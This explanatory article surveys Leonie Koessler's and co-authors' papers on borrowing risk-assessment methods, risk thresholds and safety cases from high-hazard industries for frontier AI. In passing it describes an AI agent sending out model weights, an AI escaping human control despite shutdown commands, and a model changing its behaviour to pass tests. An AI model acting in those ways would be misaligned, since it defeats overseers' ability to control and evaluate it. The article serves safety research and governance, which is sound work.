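# Leonie Koessler's work on applying the risk management of high-hazard industries to frontier AI

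## Koessler's papers and the risk assessment techniques they borrow

Leonie Koessler is a researcher who works on the regulation and risk management of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Since 2023 she and various co-authors have asked what the companies that build these systems and the governments that regulate them can learn from nuclear power, aviation and other industries in which one accident can kill many people. These industries have decades of practice in working out beforehand what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much risk is acceptable.

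Koessler trained as a lawyer in German and EU law. According to her Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Leonie Koessler*, she is a predoctoral researcher at the Initiative, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and a research affiliate at the Institute for Law & AI. Before that she worked for the German government, monitoring how state agencies carried out federal laws.

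Koessler is first author of two of the five relevant papers: *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), written with Jonas Schuett, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), on limits on tolerable risk. Elizabeth Seger led *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Schuett led *From Principles to Rules* (2024), on how detailed regulation should be, and Marie Buhl led *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), on structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The "programme" is an interpretation of the five papers together, and no single paper sets it out. Because the author teams differ, a claim in one paper can be attributed only to the people who wrote that paper.

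The 2023 paper takes its basic vocabulary from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. In risk assessment, an organisation identifies its risks and their sources, analyses their causes, consequences and likelihood, and evaluates whether they are acceptable. In risk treatment, it then acts on the risks it will not accept. For example, a developer might identify a risk by suspecting that its next model could help an amateur make a pathogen. It would then analyse which steps the model would make easier, for whom, and how often an attempt would succeed, and evaluate the risk by comparing the result with the level of risk it is prepared to run. Treatment might mean filtering the model's answers or holding the model back.

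Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, consider ISO 31000 less relevant to AI because it deals more with risks to an organisation than with risks the organisation imposes on society. Koessler and Schuett keep the standard's sequence of steps but exclude any technique that captures only business losses.

### How Koessler and Schuett chose ten techniques

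Koessler and Schuett wrote for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as or better than people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They focused on catastrophic risks, which they loosely define as risks of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths.

They started from IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues popular risk assessment techniques, then added techniques from guidelines, textbooks and conversations with risk managers in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques, though most of the popular ones were already in the standard.

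Koessler and Schuett then dropped techniques limited to business losses, those that neglect rare extreme events, those meant to keep people reliable at routine tasks, and many of those developed for hardware reliability. Their reasons for dropping the routine-task and hardware techniques depended on the state of the industry in 2023. No mistake in a routine task at an AI company seemed capable of causing a catastrophe, and hardware failure seemed a minor source of danger. They said that companies should reconsider if, for example, employees came to oversee a dangerous AI system. That now seems closer to being the case. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used developers' public documents to model a typical frontier lab, where staff ordinarily review code written by AI agents before it is added to the codebase. Methods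 for estimating how often a tired reviewer misses something may therefore be worth reconsidering.

Of the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett favoured those that can handle interactions between events, combine the views of people with different expertise, and give insight into future developments. They preferred qualitative techniques because the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe is so hard to quantify, but kept some quantitative ones, reasoning that numbers make concerns concrete and comparable.

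| Step | Technique | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Developing possible futures and examining each for risks | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Working backwards from a risk to its sources by asking "why?" | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorting known risks into categories and looking for gaps | Strongly recommended |
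| Analysis | Causal mapping | Drawing events and the ways they influence one another | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collecting expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Estimating how each event changes the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Mapping causes, consequences and controls around one event | Recommended |
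| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Examining how a system of controls can fail to keep things safe | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Standard questions for decisions that recur | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Ranking risks on a grid of consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |

The grades seem to reflect how much effort a technique takes as well as how useful it is. Cross-impact analysis and STPA are the most demanding of the ten, and both are graded only "encouraged".

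### Bow ties, Delphi and STPA step by step

To draw a bow tie, analysts write an undesired event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They add preventive controls between each cause and the event to stop the cause from producing it, and reactive controls between the event and each consequence to limit the damage. More elaborate versions also show "escalation factors", which are conditions that weaken a control, and the audits, training and maintenance that keep the controls working.

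A good example is the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), which compares safety concepts, explains that anyone who has the weights can replicate the model and may be able to exploit its full capability.

The table below shows an invented bow tie for that theft. Several of its controls come from the security measures that Carlucci and colleagues assume a frontier lab has.

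| Side of the bow tie | Cause or consequence | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An outsider logs in with a stolen password | Hardware security keys, network segmentation |
| Cause | An employee copies the files | Approval by several people before access, limits on outgoing data |
| Cause | An AI agent with internal access sends the files out | Restricted execution environment, limits on outgoing data |
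| Consequence | Nobody notices the theft for weeks | Central security monitoring with automatic alerts |
| Consequence | The thief removes the safeguards and uses the model for cyberattacks | Warnings to governments and likely targets |
| Consequence | The thief publishes the weights | Takedown requests, too late for copies already made |

An escalation factor here might be a temporary exemption from the data limits that nobody remembers to cancel. Even this rough diagram shows how weak the controls on the consequence side are. Nobody can take back a copied file, so nearly all the protection has to come before the theft. The diagram shows the controls as separate barriers, but an administrator who manages both the access approvals and the monitoring could disable the two together. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge the general limitation that bow ties assume linear chains and ignore interactions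 between causes, consequences and controls. They add that companies must guard some of the finished diagrams closely, since an attacker could use them.

The Delphi technique is a way for a group of experts to estimate a likelihood without the most outspoken member dominating. The organiser sends every expert the same questions, and each answers alone, giving reasons. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers. This usually takes two to four rounds, until the experts agree or stop changing their answers. A developer could use the technique before training a model to estimate how likely particular dangerous capabilities are to emerge, or before a release to predict how competitors will react.

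The evidence for Delphi is decent for known quantities and near-term forecasts, where it is easiest to collect. Koessler and Schuett report that in these cases Delphi usually beats both unstructured group discussion and the plain average of individual judgements. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year exercise on the mental health profession in the United States, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. Eighteen scenarios from a slow-moving field are weak support for forecasts of events that have never happened. Koessler and Schuett also warn against taking the results at face value.

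STPA comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems and is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when no part has broken. Analysts first list losses (the outcomes they want to avoid), hazards (states of the system that can lead to those losses) and constraints (the conditions that prevent the hazards). Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what feedback comes back. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, whether because it is missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too long or too short. Finally, they look for what might cause each unsafe command.

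Koessler and Schuett illustrate STPA with an example from aircraft brakes. One unsafe command is an omission, where the crew does not brake by hand when the automatic brake is providing too little. The automatic controllers can also get a false picture of what the plane is doing, because the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system works. For AI, they suggest using STPA before training an unusually capable model, with escape from human control as the loss and shutdown as one of the commands. They expect it to help more with controlling AI systems than with aligning them, meaning getting them to pursue the intended goals. Because STPA takes so long to learn and apply, they advise companies to begin with bow ties and save STPA for complex issues.

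### The dispute over fault trees and event trees

Fault trees and event trees, two well-known techniques, are not among the ten. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that would produce it, linking the failures with AND and OR. An event tree starts from an initial event and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works or fails. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use both on a large scale, to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure at nuclear plants.

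Barrett and Baum recommended the two techniques for catastrophic AI risk in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017). Koessler and Schuett reply that the techniques "may be too simplistic" on their own. Trees represent the sources of risk as yes-or-no events in linear causal chains, whereas an AI catastrophe would involve technical, economic and political factors that affect one another. Koessler and Schuett also object that Barrett and Baum gave no criteria for choosing techniques and considered only one scenario, in which a single extremely capable AI destroys humanity.

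Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and an attack succeeds only when both fail. A simple fault tree multiplies the two failure rates and puts the chance of a successful attack at one in 10,000. If a single weakness disables both safeguards, the true figure is closer to one in 100. An analyst can add the shared weakness to the tree only after thinking of it. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that classical methods assume people can identify in advance how a system can fail, and that AI systems fit this assumption poorly without significant adaptation.

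The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Koessler and Schuett allow that variations of fault trees and event trees may be very useful, and they recommend the fishbone method and the bow tie. They describe the fishbone method as a special type of fault tree and the bow tie as a fault tree joined to an event tree. It is a little odd to exclude fault trees and event trees for being too simple but recommend techniques based on them that have the same weakness. Their defence is that the bow tie adds controls and the fishbone adds categories of causes.

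Later researchers disagree about whether to use fault and event trees for AI. Touzet and colleagues adapt them, partly because a tree shows the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause an event, which helps a developer decide where to focus. Carlucci and colleagues set aside fault trees, event trees and bow ties because gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. They cite Koessler and Schuett in doing so, although Koessler and Schuett recommend bow ties. Each position is reasonable for some hazards. A tree suits the theft of model weights well because a security team can list the steps involved, which it cannot do for a slow erosion of oversight.

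### The trouble with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of severity along one side and bands of likelihood along the other. Each cell has a priority, and an organisation places its risks in the cells to decide which to treat first. Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommend" using matrices to rank catastrophic risks or their sources and to compare them with a company's other risks.

A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a single severity band covers 1,000 to 100,000 deaths, and the line between "unlikely" and "likely" is at 1%. A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths would rank above a 0.9% chance of 90,000 deaths, because both risks are in the same severity band and the first is in the higher likelihood band. Yet the expected toll is 20 deaths for the first risk (0.02 × 1,000) and 810 for the second (0.009 × 90,000).

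Risk analysts have long known about the flaws of risk matrices. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix may give a clear and correct ranking less than 10% of the time. Cox also found that matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when the more severe risks are the less frequent ones. This is awkward for anyone who wants to put AI catastrophes, which Koessler and Schuett treat as low-probability and high-impact, on the same matrix as everyday business risks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and argues for avoiding matrices altogether. Doubts have also come from a high-hazard industry. *Risk management*, an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, lists several known deficiencies after a review of 30 papers that promoted matrices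 as best practice.

Koessler and Schuett do discuss some limits of the risk matrix. Setting the scales involves value judgements, such as how much financial damage is equivalent to a given number of deaths. Describing a risk in finer detail splits it into several smaller ones, each with a lower rating. And because the scales only give an order, two risks of the lowest priority do not add up to one of the next priority. None of these limits is the misranking in the example. Their suggestion to give severity more weight than likelihood would not fix it, since both risks are in the same severity band. Narrower bands would help, and so would calculating expected harm wherever usable numbers exist. A matrix is useful for presenting risks to a board, but the case for *strongly* recommending it as a way to set priorities is weak.

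### Trials on AI systems

Koessler and Schuett call the ten techniques "by no means sufficient". They tell companies to run model evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) as well, and expect that the field will need techniques made for AI. They also admit that risk professionals elsewhere will find the list obvious. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, still cites them on fishbone diagrams and taxonomies, but warns that complex general-purpose systems can strain methods developed for bounded ones.

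Bow ties have had little use so far. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for humans losing control of a powerful AI agent. Its preventive barriers include red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and its reactive barriers include internationally coordinated shutdown. In an interview study, *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers of products built on AI agents filled in a bow tie for a risk they had tried to mitigate.

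STPA has attracted more work. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, a GovAI fellowship project, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. Mylius also observed that frontier AI companies' published safety frameworks describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. The likely objections are that STPA is slow, costly, subjective and unfamiliar to AI staff. Mylius answers that companies can apply it to their worst hazards first, and proposes a pilot that would compare the results with a company's existing analysis. STPA's advantage over current practice is plausible, but no one has measured it yet.

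Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, turned the method into a set of prompts for finding AI-specific causes of loss of control. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who recommended fault trees.) They worked with a simple control system and left out groups of interacting AI agents and self-improving systems, which are among the cases that worry people most. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to safety tools that rely on language models and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls.

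Carlucci and colleagues ran the fullest trial, applying STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent working inside a generic frontier lab. In their control structure, a safety team, a software engineer and the agent all act directly or indirectly on the company's code. One unsafe command is a shutdown order that comes after the harm. This can happen even if nothing has broken, because the alert may sit in a queue or approval may take too long. Testing the model alone would not reveal either delay. Because the study relies on public documents and used a language model to generate candidate scenarios, Carlucci and colleagues present their findings as possibilities to check. They do not rank these possibilities because developers hold the incident histories and monitoring data needed to do so.

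## Setting limits on tolerable risk from AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that regulators or companies should decide in advance what level of estimated risk is too high. They would do this by setting risk thresholds, which are limits stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. A threshold might require that releasing a model raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by no more than one percentage point.

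Koessler and her co-authors advise developers to define risk thresholds, use them to help work out which model capabilities call for extra safety measures, and then make decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities. They do not want developers to follow the numerical thresholds mechanically.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

| Threshold | What it measures | Main weakness | Proposed function |
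|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Number of operations used to train a model | Very crude stand-in for risk | First filter, to pick out models that need a closer look |
| Capability | What a model can do, according to model evaluations | Leaves out who might misuse the model and how well society can defend itself | Main trigger for extra safety measures |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Estimates are unreliable | Help in setting capability thresholds, and one consideration among several in decisions |

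The case for compute as a filter is mostly practical. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that a developer can estimate the figure cheaply before training begins, and that the company supplying the chips can check it. Developers cannot easily avoid the threshold, since using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Under the EU AI Act, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, roughly what 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips would perform in a year at full speed. The law presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", but the provider can try to show otherwise. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

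Heim and Koessler oppose choosing safety measures based on compute alone, because some models that took a lot of compute to train are harmless and some that took little are harmful. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. They recommend counting only the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so this recommendation holds up less well now.

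### Comparing an estimate with a limit

A company can use a risk threshold directly by comparing it with the estimated risk before each high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. Crossing the threshold could also have a milder consequence, such as a duty to run more model evaluations or to notify the board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

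This is how most other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so engineers cannot confirm the figure by observing it in flight. They have to infer it from what they know about the aircraft's parts and backup systems.

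UK nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Koessler and colleagues state both limits per plant-year, but per year in their general diagram of the approach. The difference matters because a per-plant limit allows the total risk to someone living near several reactors to grow with the number of plants.

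Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer in this middle region might have to add identity checks for users, then closer monitoring, and stop only when the next safeguard would cost vastly more than the harm it would prevent. Critics say that ALARP is vague and stifles innovation. Behrens and Özcan nevertheless report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the UK nuclear regulator judges each facility individually and relies more on ALARP than on numerical limits.

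Regulators set very different limits on the likelihood of large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of criteria for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances in the UK, a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and 1 in 1 million is acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, the figures are 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100 billion. An estimate of 1 in 10 million a year would therefore be acceptable under the UK criterion but 100 times the unacceptable level under the Swiss one. The two criteria apply to different activities, which may explain part of the gap, but a regulator that wanted to borrow a limit for AI would still have a very wide range to choose from.

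### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues prefer to use risk thresholds indirectly. They say this is less common elsewhere, although US nuclear regulators use safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements. For AI, the first step is to set a risk threshold. The second is to build a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI model's capabilities and other factors to harm. The third is to find the capability level at which the risk would cross the threshold, and the safety measures that would bring the risk back down. This capability level becomes the capability threshold.

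Suppose terrorists attempt a certain kind of serious attack once a decade on average, and 1% of attempts succeed. If a new AI model raised the success rate to 3%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.001 to 0.003 a year. The marginal risk, meaning the absolute increase over the baseline, would be 0.002 a year.

If the limit on marginal risk is 0.001 a year, the model exceeds it. Dividing the limit by the number of attempts a year (0.001 ÷ 0.1) gives 0.01, so the capability threshold should be a one-percentage-point increase in the success rate. The developer can then run trials to measure how much the model helps people with the relevant tasks, without estimating the total risk each time.

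But the result depends on how many attacks terrorists attempt each year, which the trials cannot measure. If they attempt one a year, the model adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, which is twenty times the limit. Even a model exactly at the capability threshold would add ten times the limit. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to *inform* decisions, not *determine* them. They think a company should also consider expert judgement and safe design principles such as redundancy, and may keep a capability threshold despite unfavourable risk estimates if it has good reason to distrust those estimates. They also suggest making some direct use of risk thresholds, in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date.

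In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues applied the indirect method to cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm expected without AI. They started from about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage and considered a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

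That implies roughly $67 billion a year in added harm from public access. But the damage figure has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and varying it alone across that range puts the result anywhere from about $13 billion to $133 billion. Most of the other inputs are Anterola and colleagues' illustrative assumptions.

They base their lowest proposed capability threshold on test results, not on this calculation. A model crosses it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model had done this before 2026, and Mythos Preview did it in six of ten attempts. The risk model helps explain why that capability matters. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any numerical limit.

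### The choices behind a number

A risk limit is hard to interpret unless it states which risks it covers. US regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) for all three together, which is about the sum of the three old limits. A developer that applied the combined limit to each danger separately would triple the total permitted risk.

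A risk limit also has to specify a period and a place. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes years to develop. US nuclear limits on individual risk cover people within 1 mile of a plant, and those on risk to society cover people within 50 miles. An AI system, however, can contribute to harm anywhere. The limit also has to specify which causes of harm count. One option is to count harm to users and harm by malicious users, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

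For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer limits on marginal risk, the increase in risk over a baseline. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They don't settle on a baseline, which could be a world without current AI systems or one that includes competitors' models. If it includes competitors' models, each company might use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

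*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines, including their own previous models and competitors' models, and warns that total risk could creep up unnoticed. If the limit on added risk is 0.001 a year and each of five successive models adds 0.0009 over the one before, every release passes, yet total risk rises by 0.0045. A fixed baseline or a separate limit on total risk would prevent this.

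Deciding how high to set the limit involves further value judgements. Greater benefits can justify a looser limit, but benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators borrowed a benefit-to-risk ratio from aviation and used company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. The cost of safety measures can also justify a looser limit, or regulators can leave the limit unchanged and account for cost through the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

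Setting a limit also involves deciding how cautious to be. A stricter limit leaves a margin for error but stops more projects that would have been safe. Some regulators are especially cautious about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a 1 in 1 billion chance per year of one that kills 1,000. Koessler and colleagues describe this decrease as exponential, but the permitted probability is inversely proportional to the square of the death toll.

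Koessler and colleagues favour having regulators set the limits, because the public bears the harm and companies have weaker incentives to protect the public. They want companies to set limits only if regulators do not. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, while companies have to prove that they meet the standard. They find that AI companies, by contrast, mostly govern themselves.

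### Objections and replies

Limits are attractive because a company has to commit to them before seeing a risk estimate it would like to explain away. A common unit also lets the company compare different dangers. Without one, it could accept ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing.

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents, and rare catastrophes are difficult to forecast in any field. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues reply that estimates should have limited weight for now, and that companies and regulators should improve them by collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. This reply concedes much of the objection, but a company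 that chooses a capability level at which to act has already made some guess about the likelihood of harm, and it is better to have that guess in writing.

Others object that a general-purpose model is like electricity, with countless effects that its maker cannot foresee or prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that tort and criminal law do not hold people liable for every harm they cause, and that regulators can similarly restrict thresholds to certain effects. The case for thresholds is strongest for single events that cause large-scale harm and involve no downstream developer who could be held accountable. This is a good answer for a biological attack, but it leaves out harms that build up over millions of ordinary uses.

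A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to underestimate it. The proposed remedies are outside assessors and checks by regulators, who could ask for a safety case. Companies could also split the estimate among assessors, with one considering how much a model helps someone devise a biological weapon, another how much it helps with acquiring the ingredients, and so on. Splitting makes manipulation harder, but it does not remove a bias that all the assessors share. If an attack needs five steps and each assessor puts the probability of one step at half its true value, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true probability.

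People still disagree about values, such as how much to spend to save a life and how much weight to give future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already answer these questions implicitly whenever they release a model, so public discussion should start soon. They are right that companies make these value judgements even without stating a number, but a precise number can make them look like technical findings.

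### Whether nuclear power and aviation are good models

Experts, including people from both industries, debated the comparison at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which shares its title with the 2024 paper, participants objected that frontier AI systems are new, constantly changing and general-purpose, with few recorded incidents. The reply was that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

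A historical example supports the reply. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* how the engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He based it on the risks people accept in everyday life, so he did not need a long record of reactor accidents.

It is harder to show that an AI system meets a risk limit than to show that a reactor does, because the AI system's failures are harder to list in advance. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure covers aircraft failures but not hijackings, whereas much of the risk from AI comes from people who intend harm and change their methods when blocked. The practice of other industries therefore supports stating a limit for AI more strongly than it supports trusting a calculation that a system meets it.

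Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers fall short of established safety practice. Writing mainly about military uses, they complain that company frameworks contain claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without quantifying them or defining catastrophe. By contrast, the strictest level in a conventional scale of safety performance requires a system to fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. They also argue that safety can be assessed only for a specific use, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk is tolerable, while technologists should only measure it.

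This is close to what Koessler and colleagues want on numbers and legitimacy. The two sides disagree mainly over whether anyone can judge a general-purpose model before knowing its use. A threshold for one danger, such as deaths from biological attacks, partly meets the demand for a specific use, though it cannot show that a model is fit for choosing military targets. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss many concerns about dangerous capabilities as speculative, but the Mythos Preview results have made that view outdated for cyberattacks.

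### Whether risk estimates have become more reliable

Since 2024, researchers have made risk estimates more detailed and easier to challenge, but there is little evidence that the estimates have become accurate. The most developed models come from the research organisation SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by SaferAI researchers and collaborators, first estimates the risk from each type of attack when attackers use little or no AI. It then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. A computer simulation repeatedly draws a value for each input from its estimated range to produce a range of possible results.

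The inputs are the weak point. In a Delphi study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI, but Anterola and colleagues note that the panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Language models supplied further estimates, which one expert screened for implausible values. The researchers linked their estimates to scores on two tests of hacking ability. The best models now score about 93% on one of them, Cybench, so it can measure little further improvement.

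*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) takes a broader approach based on nuclear and aerospace practice. Assessors work systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge and the areas of life it could affect, and trace paths to harm in both directions. They then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions. When there is no failure history, a precise probability would overstate what assessors know, but bands are harder to compare with a limit such as 0.001 a year.

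*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on its causes. These can represent the shared weaknesses that a simple fault tree misses. They also need many probabilities, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations to consider. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard networks cannot directly represent feedback loops, such as defenders and attackers responding to each other.

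*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent. It also finds that developers often leave no safety margin for errors in their assessments, and that their frameworks rarely explain how to combine separate risks into a judgement about the whole system. In September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported no consensus on the best methods. They also say that most current models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

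Jackson and colleagues also explain why it is hard to test these models against past events. Sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused, and incident records often do not show whether the attackers used AI. Measuring the difference AI makes is likely to get harder as it becomes a normal part of attackers' work, because there will be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline. Researchers may have to rely on experiments with recruited participants instead.

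## Safety cases and the choice between rules and principles

A regulator can make little use of a risk estimate without seeing how the developer reached it. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers write one before major decisions such as releasing a model, and that governments consider using safety cases to check whether developers comply with safety law.

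### Where safety cases came from

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a product was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. They could follow every rule without asking what else might go wrong. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt this approach, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. They later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

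A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Its objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a risk threshold. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and evidence, such as test results, supports the arguments. The scope specifies the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can use the system and with what safeguards.

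The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer looks for gaps, and the reviewed case then goes to a decision-maker. Inside a company, these roles could fall to a safety case team, a separate review team and senior management. A regulator can be both reviewer and decision-maker. In nuclear power, for example, the regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a plant.

It is good practice to start the safety case while designing the system and keep updating it after release. If the argument relies on a safeguard blocking a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share and revise the case if it is lower.

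### A sketch with a limit of 1 in 10 million

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a rough safety case for a hypothetical model. They do not claim it would be good enough for a real model.

| Component | Content of the sketch |
|---|---|
| Scope | A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ operations and open to anyone with a free account; an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff |
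| Objective | A yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable |
| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries |
| Evidence | A report on possible dangers, an expert consultation on capability thresholds, test results, a report by outside red-teamers and a forecast of later improvements |

The limit lies between the UK and Swiss criteria for accidents of that size. To argue that the model meets it, the developer identifies the ways the model could contribute to a disaster. For each, experts set a capability threshold (a "red line" in the sketch) below which they believe the model could not cause such harm. Tests then show that the model is below every threshold, with a margin for further training and for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software. The developer concludes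 that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10 million.

The argument depends mostly on the thresholds. Tests can show that a model is bad at a dangerous task, but not that the experts thought of every danger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they missed one, and that a missed danger would cause a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. That alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit, however badly the model does on the tests. Staying within the limit would require the chance of a missed danger to be below 1 in 10,000, and no expert consultation can justify that much confidence.

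The developer therefore needs evidence that connects capability to harm, such as studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Buhl and colleagues consider these methods early-stage and expect the first safety cases to have broad, qualitative objectives. Judging how much confidence a safety case deserves is a separate research problem. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied an established assurance method to this problem, using an argument that a model is incapable of serious cyber misuse.

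An argument from inability fails once the model crosses a threshold, because its main premise is then false. The developer must instead argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, that the model reliably avoids causing it, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not. Buhl and colleagues warn that the evidence for such arguments is much weaker. Users have found it easy to get round safeguards, and a model may change its behaviour to pass a test. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy a sufficiently advanced system until an adequate safety case for it is possible. Developers already face this problem with cyberattacks, because Mythos Preview has completed the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues propose as their lowest threshold.

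A safety case also differs from a safety framework, a developer's policy for all its frontier models. Under a framework, the developer may only have to show that a model is below a capability threshold. In a safety case, it must also explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough, which opens the framework's assumptions to review. But each safety case covers only one system, so, as with limits on marginal risk, every model could pass while the total risk kept rising.

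### When to prescribe measures and when to set outcomes

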